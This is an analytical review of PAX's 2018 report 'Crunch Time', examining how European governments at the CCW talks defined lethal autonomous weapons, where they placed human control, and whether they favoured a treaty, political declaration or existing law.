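# PAX's "Crunch Time" (2018): European positions on lethal autonomous weapons

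## What the report is and how it was made

The Dutch peace organisation PAX published *Crunch Time*, by Daan Kayser and Alice Beck, in November 2018. The report surveys what European governments said that year about lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), the United Nations' term for weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. States disagree about which weapons the term covers, and many held at the time that no such weapon existed yet. Kayser and Beck took their material from two weeks of expert talks in Geneva, arranged it by country, and ended with their own argument for a treaty.

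### The convention and its consensus rule

The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty that bans or restricts weapons that cause needless suffering to soldiers or strike civilians indiscriminately. Boulanin, Davis and Verbruggen describe it in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and lethal autonomous weapon systems* as an umbrella treaty, to which states can add a protocol for each kind of weapon. By 2018 it had five protocols, covering fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. A protocol on LAWS would fit the same design. At the end of 2018 the treaty had 125 member states, formally called High Contracting Parties. They meet every year and hold a larger Review Conference every fifth year.

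They decide by consensus. Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, explains in the Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) that one objecting state can therefore block a mandate or a decision, whereas the UN General Assembly decides by majority. Kane expected the opponents of new rules to resist any move to the Assembly for this reason. Because majority support is not enough in a consensus forum, a survey of governments' positions is useful mostly for finding where a compromise might be possible.

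LAWS came onto the agenda in November 2013, when the parties agreed to hold a four-day informal meeting of experts in 2014. Two more informal meetings followed, in 2015 and 2016. Participants exchanged views at these meetings but made no binding commitments, and the chairs wrote the reports on their own responsibility. In December 2016 the parties made the talks formal by setting up an open-ended Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), "open-ended" meaning that every party may take part. The decision is recorded in the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016). Kayser and Beck call this conference the sixth in their introduction, but their endnote correctly calls it the fifth. The sixth took place in December 2021, according to the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022).

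The change from informal meetings to a GGE mattered because the GGE has to adopt a report, which it does by consensus. It submits the report to the annual Meeting of the High Contracting Parties, which then decides what happens next, also by consensus. The first session planned for 2017 was cancelled because states had not paid their contributions, and the experts met for only one week that November. In 2018 they met for the full ten days, from 9 to 13 April and from 27 to 31 August, with Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India as chair.

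PAX launched *Crunch Time* at the UN in Geneva in the week of the 2018 annual meeting, which ran from 21 to 23 November. The parties were due to decide that Friday whether the GGE would continue in 2019, for how many days, and with what mandate. The group had recommended another ten days under its existing mandate, according to the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018). Some governments wanted a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and others wanted a political declaration without legal force. The parties renewed the existing mandate and cut the recommended ten days to seven.

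The survey refers throughout to two pieces of existing law. The first is international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. Three of its rules bear directly on who or what may choose a target. Distinction requires an attacker to tell soldiers and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan and carry out an attack to take feasible steps to spare civilians. All three rules call for judgement about a particular situation, which is why so much of the debate is about whether a machine could ever comply with them.

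Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state carries out this Article 36 review for its own weapons, so a government can favour more and better reviews without accepting any new limit on lethal autonomous weapons, as several in the survey did.

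### PAX and the campaign for a ban

PAX, based in Utrecht, says its purpose is to protect civilians against acts of war, end armed violence and build peace. It describes itself as independent of political interests, but it was not neutral on this subject. It worked for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons as a member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations founded in 2013. Speaking for the campaign on 13 April 2018, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch asked states to agree on what counts as acceptable human control and to prohibit weapons that fall short of it (Wareham, 2018, *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts*).

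PAX also took part in the meetings it surveyed. According to *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), a speakers' list kept by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, Miriam Struyk addressed the delegates for PAX on 9 April, and a PAX representative spoke again on 29 August in the debate on policy options. Kayser and Beck thank Struyk for her input. Kayser led PAX's programme on autonomous weapons and argued at the launch that a legally binding instrument would be the most effective remedy.

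None of this makes the survey unreliable. The country entries are mostly dated quotations, so anyone who has the original statements can check them, and PAX invited governments to send corrections. Campaigners who hope to persuade diplomats also have good reason to quote them accurately. The risk is greater in the choice of quotations and in the wording of the summary, where Kayser and Beck had to use common terms for positions that twenty governments had each worded differently.

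### From statements to summary

"Crunch Time" draws on what governments said at the April and August sessions in Geneva and on working papers that some of them submitted, such as those of France, Poland and the United Kingdom and a joint paper by Estonia and Finland. Kayser and Beck translated French and Spanish statements themselves. PAX's survey of the previous year had also drawn on national policies and other forums. In the 2018 report, a government that had explained its position at home but not in Geneva has little or no entry. The entries also cover only the positions of governments. Kayser and Beck report in their introduction that the Belgian parliament called for a prohibition on killer robots in July 2018, but the entry on Belgium includes only what Belgian diplomats said.

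They then sorted the material by the agenda of the talks. The GGE had four substantive items:

- characterisation, or which systems the talks are about
- the human element in the use of lethal force
- possible military applications of the technology
- options for dealing with the humanitarian and security challenges

Kayser and Beck kept the first, second and fourth as the fixed headings of their entries. Because there were few statements on military applications, they used them only where they seemed relevant. This is sensible, but the survey therefore has little on what European armed forces might want such weapons for.

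The entries follow in alphabetical order. Each consists of short quotations joined by a few words of paraphrase, with endnotes that give the speaker and the date. France and Germany each have an entry and share another for their joint statements. The entries vary widely in length. Those on Austria and the United Kingdom have 23 endnotes each, while those on Greece and Luxembourg have six each. Greece and Luxembourg each spoke once, on the first day of the April meeting. Reaching Critical Will lists Italy as a speaker on 30 August, but the Italian entry stops at April, perhaps because no written text was available. One endnote dates an Austrian statement to August 2019, nine months after the survey came out.

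A summary under the same three headings follows the entries, and PAX then argues for a treaty in the conclusion. The step from entries to summary is the least transparent part of the method. Kayser and Beck give no rule for deciding when a government "supports" something, and apart from two tallies they use terms such as "most states", "several" and "a few". They also mix some advocacy into the description. In the summary, they note that a number of states want to leave existing weapons out of the debate, then object on PAX's behalf that this would not be logical.

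### Who spoke and who did not

The survey covers 33 states: the then 28 members of the European Union, the four members of the European Free Trade Association (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland) and the Holy See. Kayser and Beck define this group in an endnote but do not list which members spoke.

| Basis of the entry | Number | States |
|---|---|---|
| Own statements at the 2018 GGE sessions | 20 | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Holy See, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, United Kingdom |
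| Alignment with the EU statement | 1 | Latvia |
| Statement at the UN General Assembly only | 1 | Liechtenstein |
| No statement | 11 | Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Denmark, Hungary, Iceland, Lithuania, Malta, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia |

Kayser and Beck write in the summary that 19 European states made statements at the GGE. They do not list them, so it is unclear which of the 20 they left out. Reaching Critical Will's list supports the figure of 20 and shows that Latvia also spoke. The error hardly affects the result they draw from the figure, since the 11 states they count as supporting a political declaration are more than half of either 19 or 20, though only a third of the 33 states in the survey.

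Nine of the 11 states that made no statement are on the United Nations attendance list for the two sessions. The other two, Iceland and Malta, are not, and neither is Liechtenstein. Why the nine made no statement is unknown. They may have been content with what the EU said for them, or had no settled view. Kane points out that many missions in Geneva have few staff and that many delegates lack the legal and scientific background to argue forcefully in the discussions.

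The survey leaves out Russia, Belarus, Turkey, Serbia and several other countries wholly or partly in Europe that attended the talks. Kayser and Beck name Russia among the small group of states that considered any concrete measure premature. Their finding that European states want the CCW to work towards concrete results holds for the countries they count as European, but would not hold under a wider definition that included Russia.

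The summary's boldest claim is that there appear to be several points on which "all European states agree". Kayser and Beck list two such points, that the CCW is the right forum and that international law, including IHL, applies fully to LAWS. They add, more cautiously, a shared belief in a "red line" for autonomy, a consensus on meaningful human control, and a common wish for concrete policy outcomes. The entries alone give no basis for extending any of these points to the 11 states that said nothing.

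In April 2018 the EU's delegate made a statement on behalf of all 28 member states, published as the European Union's *Group of Governmental Experts Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2018). This statement is better evidence than the entries, but Kayser and Beck cite it only in the endnote on Latvia, although it also covers ten of the 11 silent states. Iceland, the eleventh, did not join the statement, so the survey contains no Icelandic position.

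The joint statement directly supports the two main points. In it, the EU called the CCW the relevant international forum and affirmed that international law applies to all weapons, including LAWS. The GGE's report, which needed the consent of every participating party, affirms much the same. Russia and the United States therefore accepted both points too, so we learn little from them about Europe in particular. Liechtenstein told the General Assembly that the resistance of "very few States" should not keep the large majority from establishing new standards, which sounds more like impatience with the consensus rule than confidence in the CCW.

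The remaining points have less support. The EU held that humans should make the decisions on lethal force and exert "sufficient control" over the weapons they use. This is close to the consensus that Kayser and Beck describe, but the 28 governments did not agree on the phrase "meaningful human control". In its *EU Statement* (2018) to the November meeting, the European Union asked for few concrete outcomes: at least as many days of talks as in 2018 and further recommendations, "without closing off any particular future option". Austria, which wanted a treaty, and France, which thought one premature, could both agree to that.

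## What governments meant by autonomous weapons and human control

Any rule on LAWS, whether legally binding or not, would apply only to the weapons that fit its definition. In 2018 European governments' definitions differed so much that some covered missiles already in service and others covered only machines that nobody had built.

### Narrow and broad definitions

France had the narrowest definition. As Kayser and Beck translate it, a LAWS would have "total autonomy, without any form of human supervision from the moment of activation". It would operate outside any chain of command and could override the rules people had given it and write new ones without approval. France said that no such weapon existed and that, on current knowledge, one would have no military use.

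The United Kingdom reserved the term for a machine "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". Such a machine could choose its own course of action without depending on human oversight, although a human might still monitor it. British diplomats said that these weapons did not exist either, and that a weapon working within bounded parameters was not fully autonomous. They also told the GGE that autonomy was a matter of degree, which fits poorly with a definition that requires something like comprehension.

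The British disarmament group Article 36 objected in *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control* that this approach excluded the weapons closest to development from the discussion. Britain had promised not to develop LAWS, but this meant little if the term covered only machines that might never be possible. Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) credited the defence ministry with "some welcome flexibility" in a newer paper on human-machine teams, probably after pressure from a House of Lords committee. The definition in the survey dates from April.

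Germany and Greece also used narrow definitions. Germany called the ability to learn and develop self-awareness "an indispensable attribute" of autonomy. Greece described a weapon that learns, adapts to its surroundings and, once launched, carries out a mission that nobody can end. Italy wanted to discuss only fully autonomous offensive weapons, and excluded those with "some fully autonomous functions". Italy, Spain and Sweden agreed with France and the UK that LAWS did not yet exist.

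Estonia used a much broader definition, "any weapon system that can select and engage targets without human intervention". It followed the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which calls selecting and attacking a target the "critical functions" of a weapon. In the ICRC's wording, "select" includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target, as quoted in a briefing by UNA-UK (2018), the British United Nations association. Estonia accepted that its definition went beyond LAWS. The definition excluded only platforms whose operators make the targeting decisions in real time.

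Switzerland described autonomous weapons as those that partly or fully replace a human in tasks governed by IHL, notably in the targeting cycle, the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Its diplomats warned against a rigid list of criteria that no weapon would meet. They also explained why several popular criteria were irrelevant. For example, switching a weapon off does not undo what it has already done, and a simple weapon that cannot learn may still be highly autonomous in its critical functions.

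The Dutch definition is the most concrete. It covers a weapon that selects and engages targets matching preset criteria without human intervention, after a human has decided to deploy it knowing that nobody can stop the attack once it has begun. The Dutch and Swiss texts in the survey match those in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, which cites the governments' own documents.

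Ireland's proposed definition covers any weapon that can deliver lethal effects autonomously, whether or not it also finds and selects the target. Norway defined LAWS as weapons that lack "adequate, meaningful or necessary human judgement and control" over selecting and attacking targets. Applying Norway's definition therefore requires a legal judgement about whether human control is adequate, and a weapon under adequate control is not a LAWS, however much it does by itself.

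Estonia and Finland's joint working paper proposed terms that help compare these definitions. It distinguished automation, meaning predictable, pre-programmed responses within a defined task, from autonomy, the ability to perform a task in a self-sufficient and self-governing way. It used a third term, independence, for a system's ability to decide the ultimate goals of its own functioning. The weapon France described, which rewrites its own rules, comes close to independence. The Estonian and Dutch definitions require much less, and could include weapons that other governments would call automated. Estonia and Finland conceded that the border between automated and autonomous "is not clear-cut".

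The GGE's chair, Ambassador Gill, offered four approaches to what the agenda called characterisation:

- The separative approach sorts characteristics into those that are relevant to the convention and those that are not.
- The cumulative approach collects characteristics such as mobility or targeting performance in a master list, then assesses them against technical, legal or security criteria.
- The accountability approach leaves levels of autonomy aside and looks at which decisions people hand over to a machine, and in what context.
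- The purpose-oriented approach starts from the consequences that states want or want to avoid.

In *Still in pursuit of the unizonk*, a conference report for Reaching Critical Will, Pytlak (2018) writes that France preferred the separative approach because it quickly shows what to exclude, while Germany's preference was closest to the cumulative approach. Austria found cumulative lists long and not very effective. Pytlak adds that the framework did not always fit how governments organised their own ideas. Her title comes from a Chinese remark in 2017 that some delegates were talking about unicorns and others about zebras and donkeys.

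Kayser and Beck conclude that many European states saw little use in a technical focus. Austria, Finland and the Holy See said something like this, but the German and Greek definitions consist mainly of technical capacities.

### An anti-ship missile as a test

Sweden mentioned the RBS15 anti-ship missile as an existing weapon that does not remain under human control at all times. Suppose a crew fires such a missile towards an area where it expects an enemy warship. The missile searches the area with its own radar and attacks a ship that matches stored criteria, and nobody can redirect or recall it. The table applies the definitions to this case. Its verdicts follow from the quoted texts, but the governments did not state them.

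| Definition | Covers the missile? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| France | No | It cannot override its rules or write new ones |
| United Kingdom | No | It works within fixed parameters and does not understand intent |
| Germany | No | It does not learn and has no self-awareness |
| Greece | No | Nobody can end its mission, but it does not learn |
| Italy | No | It already exists and follows prescriptive rules |
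| Norway | Unclear | The answer depends on whether the crew's control is adequate |
| Ireland | Probably | It carries out the attack without a human |
| Estonia | Yes | It selects and attacks the ship without human intervention |
| Switzerland | Yes | It replaces a human in part of the targeting cycle |
| Netherlands | Yes | It picks a ship by preset criteria, and nobody can stop the attack |

Whether the missile meets a definition also depends on how the crew uses it. If the crew had identified a particular ship before launch and the missile only homed in on it, a human would have selected the target, and the Estonian and Dutch definitions would probably no longer apply. This dependence on use supports Finland's suggestion to speak of systems with autonomous features or functions instead of "autonomous systems".

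### Where governments placed human control

Because the definitions were so hard to reconcile, many delegates preferred to discuss the role of humans. Almost every European government that spoke wanted people to keep control over the use of force, but governments differed on when people should exercise that control.

Austria and Luxembourg wanted humans to control the choice of target and the attack. Austria called these functions "particularly decisive" for compliance with IHL and said that the analysis behind them should not be left to algorithms. Luxembourg asked for an element of meaningful human control during target selection and for "the ultimate decision of taking a human life". In the statements that Kayser and Beck quote, neither government said whether a human must approve each individual target or may approve a type of target in advance, which would determine whether a missile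 like the RBS15 meets their requirements.

Poland and Belgium put more emphasis on the ability to intervene. Poland said that IHL requires human control over selecting and attacking targets and "primarily, an ability to intervene after activation", including by switching the system off. Belgium wanted people to be able to monitor an autonomous weapon's internal computations from outside, and to deactivate the weapon or return it to remote control at any time. Belgium was willing to let the weapon take part in the legal assessment, but said a human "should at minimum monitor" the process. Austria, by contrast, could not envisage "mere algorithms" lawfully taking such decisions.

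The Netherlands and Estonia placed human control mainly in the decision to deploy a weapon and the targeting process around it. In the Dutch account, several people share control by assessing the situation, deciding whether deployment would be lawful, and setting the weapon's goal, which may be a type of target rather than a specific one. Estonia called the decision to use the weapon "perhaps the most critical" point of human involvement. Its diplomats added that operators sometimes gain control over force by giving up some of their ability to adjust it, as with precision-guided munitions. In their joint paper, Estonia and Finland held that meaningful control does not have to be exercised at the moment force is delivered.

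Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) consider the Dutch approach too permissive because commanders could satisfy it at the planning stage. More generally, they think proposals like this one end up either too permissive or too restrictive by trying to apply one formula to every weapon and every use.

The United Kingdom and Germany both wanted human control to cover a weapon's entire life cycle. The UK's working paper built on the chair's "sunrise" slide, a diagram that traces the human role from political direction and research through testing, deployment and use to assessment afterwards. British diplomats said that a human must always direct lethal force. They also wanted to establish which functions people could delegate to machines, and called for more work on when these could include parts of mission planning and the execution of an attack. Germany, however, insisted on sufficient control "at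 least over the critical functions", which brings its position closer to Austria's than its life-cycle language suggests.

Control through design is attractive for weapons that must act faster than people can. Finland proposed that where operators can exert less control, designers and manufacturers should exert more and bear more responsibility. Switzerland thought that programmers might one day exercise a significant level of control in advance. But a commander cannot learn from design and testing whether a civilian ship has entered the area since launch. France addressed part of this problem in its working paper. It held that the most important factor was the operator's ability to assess and control the system, rather than the system's predictability in itself. France also wanted communication links through which the chain of command could adjust a mission, but accepted that these might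 be intermittent.

Sweden objected to the demand that weapons remain under control "at all times". Besides the RBS15, it cited submarines, which avoid constant communication with their base because transmissions could reveal their position. A rule requiring a permanent link would conflict with how navies already operate. This is a strong objection to continuous control, but it does not apply to accounts that place control before launch. It is also compatible with requiring intervention only where feasible, which is roughly the position the GGE took. The GGE's report, as published by the United Nations, suggests that human responsibility could extend to intervention "to the extent possible or feasible", where IHL makes it necessary.

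### The red line and the consensus on control

These differences bear directly on the "red line" and the consensus on meaningful human control that Kayser and Beck report in their summary.

The entries support a red line of some kind, since no government defended a weapon that sets its own goals outside any chain of command, but governments drew the line in very different places. France drew it at a machine that did not exist and that France considered militarily useless, so the French armed forces would give up nothing by respecting it. Germany rejected weapons that completely exclude humans from the decision to use lethal force. The Netherlands rejected weapons that could change their own goals. Under the Dutch definition, an autonomous weapon could still be under meaningful human control and therefore acceptable. Austria drew the line at the critical functions, which could affect weapons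 much closer to those in use. Estonia said openly that the difficulty was deciding where on the spectrum autonomy becomes a legal and ethical problem.

Seven of the 20 governments that spoke on human control wanted it to be "meaningful", some of them adding another adjective. Others said "sufficient" or "appropriate", or used no adjective. Kayser and Beck reasonably consider a debate about the best adjective unproductive. Which weapons would meet the requirement matters more, and a munition that delegates discussed at the GGE shows how much the answer can vary.

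The United Nations report describes it as an anti-tank artillery weapon whose warhead carries two smaller munitions. Each scans an area 200 metres across with heat and radar sensors, attacks if it detects a target, and otherwise self-destructs. People choose only the target area, and nobody can abort the attack once the munitions are released. The weapon had been in service for fifteen years and had passed legal reviews in two states. On the Dutch and Estonian accounts, a commander who chose the area properly could have exercised enough control. The weapon would not meet Poland's requirement that people be able to intervene after activation, or Belgium's that they be able to deactivate a weapon at any time. Under Austria's approach, the answer would depend on whether choosing an area counts as selecting a target. These conclusions are inferred from the governments' general statements, since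 none of them assessed this weapon in the survey.

Kayser and Beck acknowledge this problem later in their summary, where they ask whether human control means "continuous real time control" or whether the decision to deploy a weapon is enough, and call for more work on the concept. They also note that a small number of states would accept control over deployment alone. The claim of consensus at the start of the summary should have included the same caveat, because a reader who stops there will assume that states using the same phrase agree on what it requires.

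Other researchers reached a similar view. In *Preventive regulation of autonomous weapon systems*, a study for the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, Dahlmann and Dickow (2019) saw a consensus emerging on the principle of human control but not on its legal form, and urged the German government to explain what it meant by the term. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, wrote that international agreement extended only to the principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on lethal force. They added that even supporters of meaningful human control had not settled what it requires. Eklund, in *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, went further and concluded that the concept was not yet defined well enough to be the basis for any regulation.

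### Should the rules cover existing weapons?

Several governments wanted to keep weapons already in service out of the talks. Spain excluded systems that protect ships, aircraft and vehicles against incoming missiles. Greece said that highly autonomous defensive weapons had raised no questions about compliance with international law, even though they sometimes act fully autonomously because there is so little time to stop a threat.

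Kayser and Beck write that, on public information, existing systems appear to be under meaningful human control because of limits on time, space and type of target. They recommend using these systems as examples to work out what such control requires. PAX did not claim that the systems were unlawful, but it opposed exempting them automatically. An existing weapon is not necessarily under adequate human control, and manufacturers keep adding autonomous functions to older designs. A weapon exempted in 2018 might work very differently after an upgrade, so PAX wanted the same norm to apply to all systems.

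Finland likewise thought it "problematic to set different standards" for existing and new weapons. This position supports PAX's view that both should be treated equally, but does not establish how strict the common standard should be. Finland also expected that people could trust systems to operate in a larger space as technology develops.

Sweden replied that a common standard could cover the wrong weapons. It said some of the proposed definitions would include anti-ship and air-to-air missiles that complied with IHL and caused no humanitarian concern, putting them "in the same basket as 'Terminators'". Even the phrase "target selection and attack" could describe weapons already in use. Sweden therefore suggested looking separately at anti-personnel weapons, which target people, and anti-materiel weapons, which target objects such as ships. It is technically easier to tell a warship from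 a civilian vessel than a soldier from a civilian. The distinction answers part of the concern about wrongly identified targets, but warships also have people on board, so Austria's ethical objection to leaving life-and-death decisions to a machine would still apply.

Long use of a weapon system also may not prove that humans control it adequately. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, argues that decades of operating them have created an unspoken norm for what counts as appropriate interaction between humans and machines. States that take current practice as their benchmark may adopt that norm without examining it.

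Norway's position offers a way to avoid part of the dispute. Norway also excluded highly automatic weapons already in use, but on the grounds that they operate within "tightly constrained spatial and temporal limits". Kayser and Beck rely on much the same limits to judge that existing weapons are under control. If these limits justify the exemption, a new weapon that stays within them should also be exempt, and an old missile should lose its exemption if an upgrade lets it search a much larger area for much longer.

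## Treaty, political declaration or existing law

The GGE's 2018 report sorts the proposals for dealing with LAWS into four categories: a legally binding instrument, a political declaration, better application of existing law, and no further legal measures. Delegates did not think these necessarily excluded one another, and several European governments spoke in favour of more than one.

### What each option would have required

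In August 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed that the annual meeting in November set up a new expert group to negotiate a binding treaty "to ensure meaningful human control over critical functions" in LAWS. This mandate would have committed the parties to negotiate, but not to any particular result. Negotiators would still have had to settle what meaningful human control requires, which governments disputed. A finished treaty would have bound only the states that joined it. As Boulanin and colleagues point out, not every member of the CCW has ratified all of its existing protocols.

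A treaty could take two forms. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted a complete ban on developing and using LAWS, which would require states to agree on which weapons are forbidden. The ICRC had described a positive obligation for states to keep meaningful human control over their weapons, which would require them to agree on what people must be able to do with any weapon they use. The joint mandate used the language of the positive obligation, although Austria also said that it wanted to prohibit weapons outside such control. Austria expected a rule about control to be flexible enough to cover future technology.

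France and Germany proposed a political declaration in a 2017 working paper. By August 2018 they still had no draft, and said they would submit one "at an appropriate time". According to their joint statements, governments would affirm that international law applies in full, that humans are accountable for the use of lethal weapons, and that humans take the ultimate decision on lethal force. They would also commit to sufficient human control, meaning that people must have enough information about the weapon and its surroundings and understand how the two interact. Each government would then develop practical measures at home to carry out these commitments, and a code of conduct could follow.

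Governments already agreed on much of this. In its 2018 report, the GGE affirmed that IHL applies fully and that humans must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons. The declaration would have added the requirement of information and understanding, and a promise to take national measures. A government that ignored it would have faced criticism from other governments but would not have broken the law.

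According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Heed the European Parliament's Call* (2018), Germany regarded the declaration as an interim measure before negotiations on new law, while France, the other sponsor, saw it as the end goal. The survey's entry on France supports this, since French diplomats called a treaty "neither realistic nor desirable". Germany separately proposed that the GGE's 2019 mandate focus on "exploring and agreeing options for an Outcome Document", which left the document's legal form open.

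Relying on existing law would have created no new obligations. Its supporters wanted states to apply IHL better, mainly by reviewing new weapons under Article 36. In a statement published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS, the EU called these reviews a key mechanism for establishing whether a state could lawfully develop, produce or use a particular LAWS. Kayser and Beck count 14 states that mentioned reviews. Finland wanted more states to join Additional Protocol I, which requires these reviews, and Bulgaria wanted public access to the procedures and results. Greece thought that Article 36 and the Martens Clause already provided the necessary legal framework. The Martens Clause, an old provision of IHL, protects people under the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience where no treaty covers a case. The Holy See called the clause a "regulating compass" but hoped for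 a new legal and ethical framework.

Reviews of autonomous weapons are also difficult to carry out. Knut Dörmann, the ICRC's chief legal officer, told the August session that a state must first decide when a modified weapon needs a new review, then choose its criteria, find people with the right expertise, and deal with behaviour that tests cannot fully predict. Delegates asked whether a weapon that learns would need a new review every time it changed itself. They also found it hard to judge the quality of reviews because states had published few of them. According to the United Nations report, some objected that outside verification could interfere in a state's national affairs. Better reviews therefore depended largely on what each government was willing to do and disclose.

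Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States considered any concrete action premature. PAX did not survey these countries, but each could block a decision under the consensus rule.

### Ireland's oversight body

In April Ireland suggested an oversight regime, possibly a subsidiary body of the CCW, that would continuously monitor new autonomous weapons and report to member states on whether the weapons were likely to comply with IHL. Sweden supported the idea. As Sweden described it, government experts with technical knowledge would report on developments and give early warning.

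Sweden's version is weaker than Ireland's because the body would only tell governments what technology engineers can now build. Ireland's would also report on likely compliance, which means judging particular weapons. States that regarded verification of their weapon reviews as interference would probably have objected to the Irish version for the same reason.

Other governments proposed expert groups with more limited tasks. The Netherlands was open to a group that would write a guide to what existing law requires, Spain to a committee that would analyse the risks of new technology, and the United Kingdom to a group that would review emerging technologies. The Franco-German paper of 2017 had also included a committee of technical experts, according to a later working paper published by the United Nations (2021). Such a group could have been set up with a treaty, with a declaration or without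 either, which may be why governments that disagreed about new law could all consider one.

### How many governments supported a declaration

Kayser and Beck write that 11 of the 19 European states that spoke at the GGE supported a political declaration, but they do not name the 11. The statements in the country entries vary widely in strength, so the total depends on which ones count as support.

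| Position in the entries | States | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes or clearly backs a declaration | France, Germany, Belgium, Bulgaria, Finland, Luxembourg, Norway, Spain, Switzerland | 9 |
| Sees merit or interest in one | Ireland, Italy, Poland, Sweden | 13 |
| Is open to discussing one | Netherlands, United Kingdom | 15 |

None of these thresholds produces 11. Kayser and Beck may have counted two of the four states in the middle row. Italy is a likely candidate, because it called a declaration "an interesting proposal" and said it shared the views in the Franco-German paper. Sweden called the proposal "interesting and worth pursuing", and Poland saw an opportunity to develop a declaration affirming the wish to keep human control. A reader could reasonably place any of these three a row higher.

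The figure of 11 is therefore plausible, but "over half" is true only if expressions of interest count as support. Kayser and Beck write that there were 19 speakers, but their own entries show 20. Nine states are slightly less than half of either total, and thirteen are about two thirds. The widest count leaves out only Austria, Estonia, Greece, the Holy See and Slovenia, and the survey quotes none of them as opposing a declaration. The idea met with little resistance in Europe, although it had fewer firm supporters than the summary implies.

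Supporters of a declaration also differed on what should follow it. Bulgaria called it an interim step towards "more tangible outcomes". Belgium considered the Franco-German options the most realistic way forward but did not exclude legal options once the debate had matured. Switzerland said it would take part in treaty negotiations if a consensus emerged to start them. Luxembourg described the declaration as a first step, to be followed by a code of conduct with politically binding rules. Norway had not decided whether new law was necessary, and saw a declaration as a possible compromise between governments that wanted a treaty and those that considered existing law sufficient.

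### Who wanted a treaty

Kayser and Beck also claim that Austria, the Holy See and Liechtenstein were the only European states that saw a legal instrument as the only adequate measure, but the statements they quote do not fully support this claim.

Austria comes closest. It said that the challenges of LAWS "require a clear regulation", supported a legally binding prohibition, and helped draft the mandate. But it also called Article 36 "very valuable", so it did not dismiss other measures, even if it thought them insufficient. Liechtenstein saw a need for new legal obligations and supported efforts to establish binding standards, but the quoted passages do not compare these with other options. The Holy See's entry does not mention a treaty. Its diplomats spoke of an "imperative duty to act promptly" and hoped for a "consensual legal and ethical framework", which could describe several outcomes.

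The Holy See's wider record explains why PAX included it. Wareham (2018), in *Report on Activities*, lists the Holy See among the states calling for a ban and dates its first statement to May 2014. After the April session, the campaign's list had 26 entries. Fourteen were Latin American (Mexico, Guatemala, Nicaragua, Costa Rica, Panama, Cuba, Colombia, Venezuela, Ecuador, Peru, Bolivia, Brazil, Chile and Argentina), six were African (Egypt, Algeria, Ghana, Uganda, Djibouti and Zimbabwe) and four were Asian (China, Pakistan, Iraq and the State of Palestine). The only European entries were the Holy See and Austria, the one EU member, so Liechtenstein was not on the list.

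Chinese diplomats told the campaign that they wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons, but not their development or production. According to Boulanin and colleagues, the ban would also cover only weapons that met five conditions: they are lethal, they are fully autonomous, nobody can stop them after activation, they cannot discriminate between the conditions of an attack, and they can evolve. Such a ban would have left China free to build these weapons, and to use any weapon that did not meet all five conditions.

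Wareham also kept a longer list of 32 states that wanted to negotiate new law of some kind, and another of about a dozen that did not, including Belgium, France, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Kayser and Beck write that a legally binding instrument had the most support of any option in the CCW as a whole. This may well be right, particularly since the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, asked for one in a joint working paper. But little of that support came from Europe.

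Slovenia is harder to classify. It suggested that the international community regulate the development and use of LAWS, "for example, by adopting a new additional protocol". This is a more explicit request for a treaty than anything in the Holy See's entry, and Kayser and Beck quote it directly after naming their three states. But Slovenia did not want a ban. It considered a complete moratorium unfeasible and supported developing autonomous weapons under strict conditions, including control by state actors and benefits for global security. Its protocol would presumably have permitted some of these weapons.

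Ireland became more cautious about a treaty during 2018. In April it suggested that legally binding regulations could confirm that only autonomous weapons under human control should be used. In August it still saw merit in a legal option but thought it "somewhat premature" to begin negotiations immediately, because states had no common understanding of what lethal autonomous weapons systems were.

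### PAX's argument and the replies to it

In their conclusion, Kayser and Beck argue that a treaty would serve European states' own interests. They interpret the support for a declaration as an attempt to balance two concerns, since European governments have technologically advanced armed forces and do not want to limit their options, but also have a tradition of upholding legal and ethical norms.

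PAX argues that any military advantage in that balance will be temporary and limited, because the technology will probably spread to many kinds of actors once somebody has developed it. It also argues that without a legally binding instrument, states are likely to enter an arms race that threatens international peace and security. PAX concludes that Europe would gain more from a treaty that guarantees human control than from a brief technological lead.

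The first step is plausible, but it does not by itself favour a treaty. If autonomous weapons spread widely, a European state that had given them up might face opponents that had not. Much would depend on whether the major military powers joined the treaty, and in 2018 Russia and the United States did not even want to negotiate one. Kayser and Beck do not discuss this problem, or how anyone would verify compliance. The second step has the same weakness, because a treaty can restrain an arms race only among the states that accept it. It could still discourage other states by making the weapons less acceptable, but PAX would have needed to argue for that separately.

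Sweden objected that a binding instrument needs a definition, which the GGE did not have. It also rejected the comparison with the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. Armed forces had used those weapons for decades, their design was well known, and their harm to civilians gave states convincing reasons to act. In Sweden's view, LAWS did not exist yet and so had no such record.

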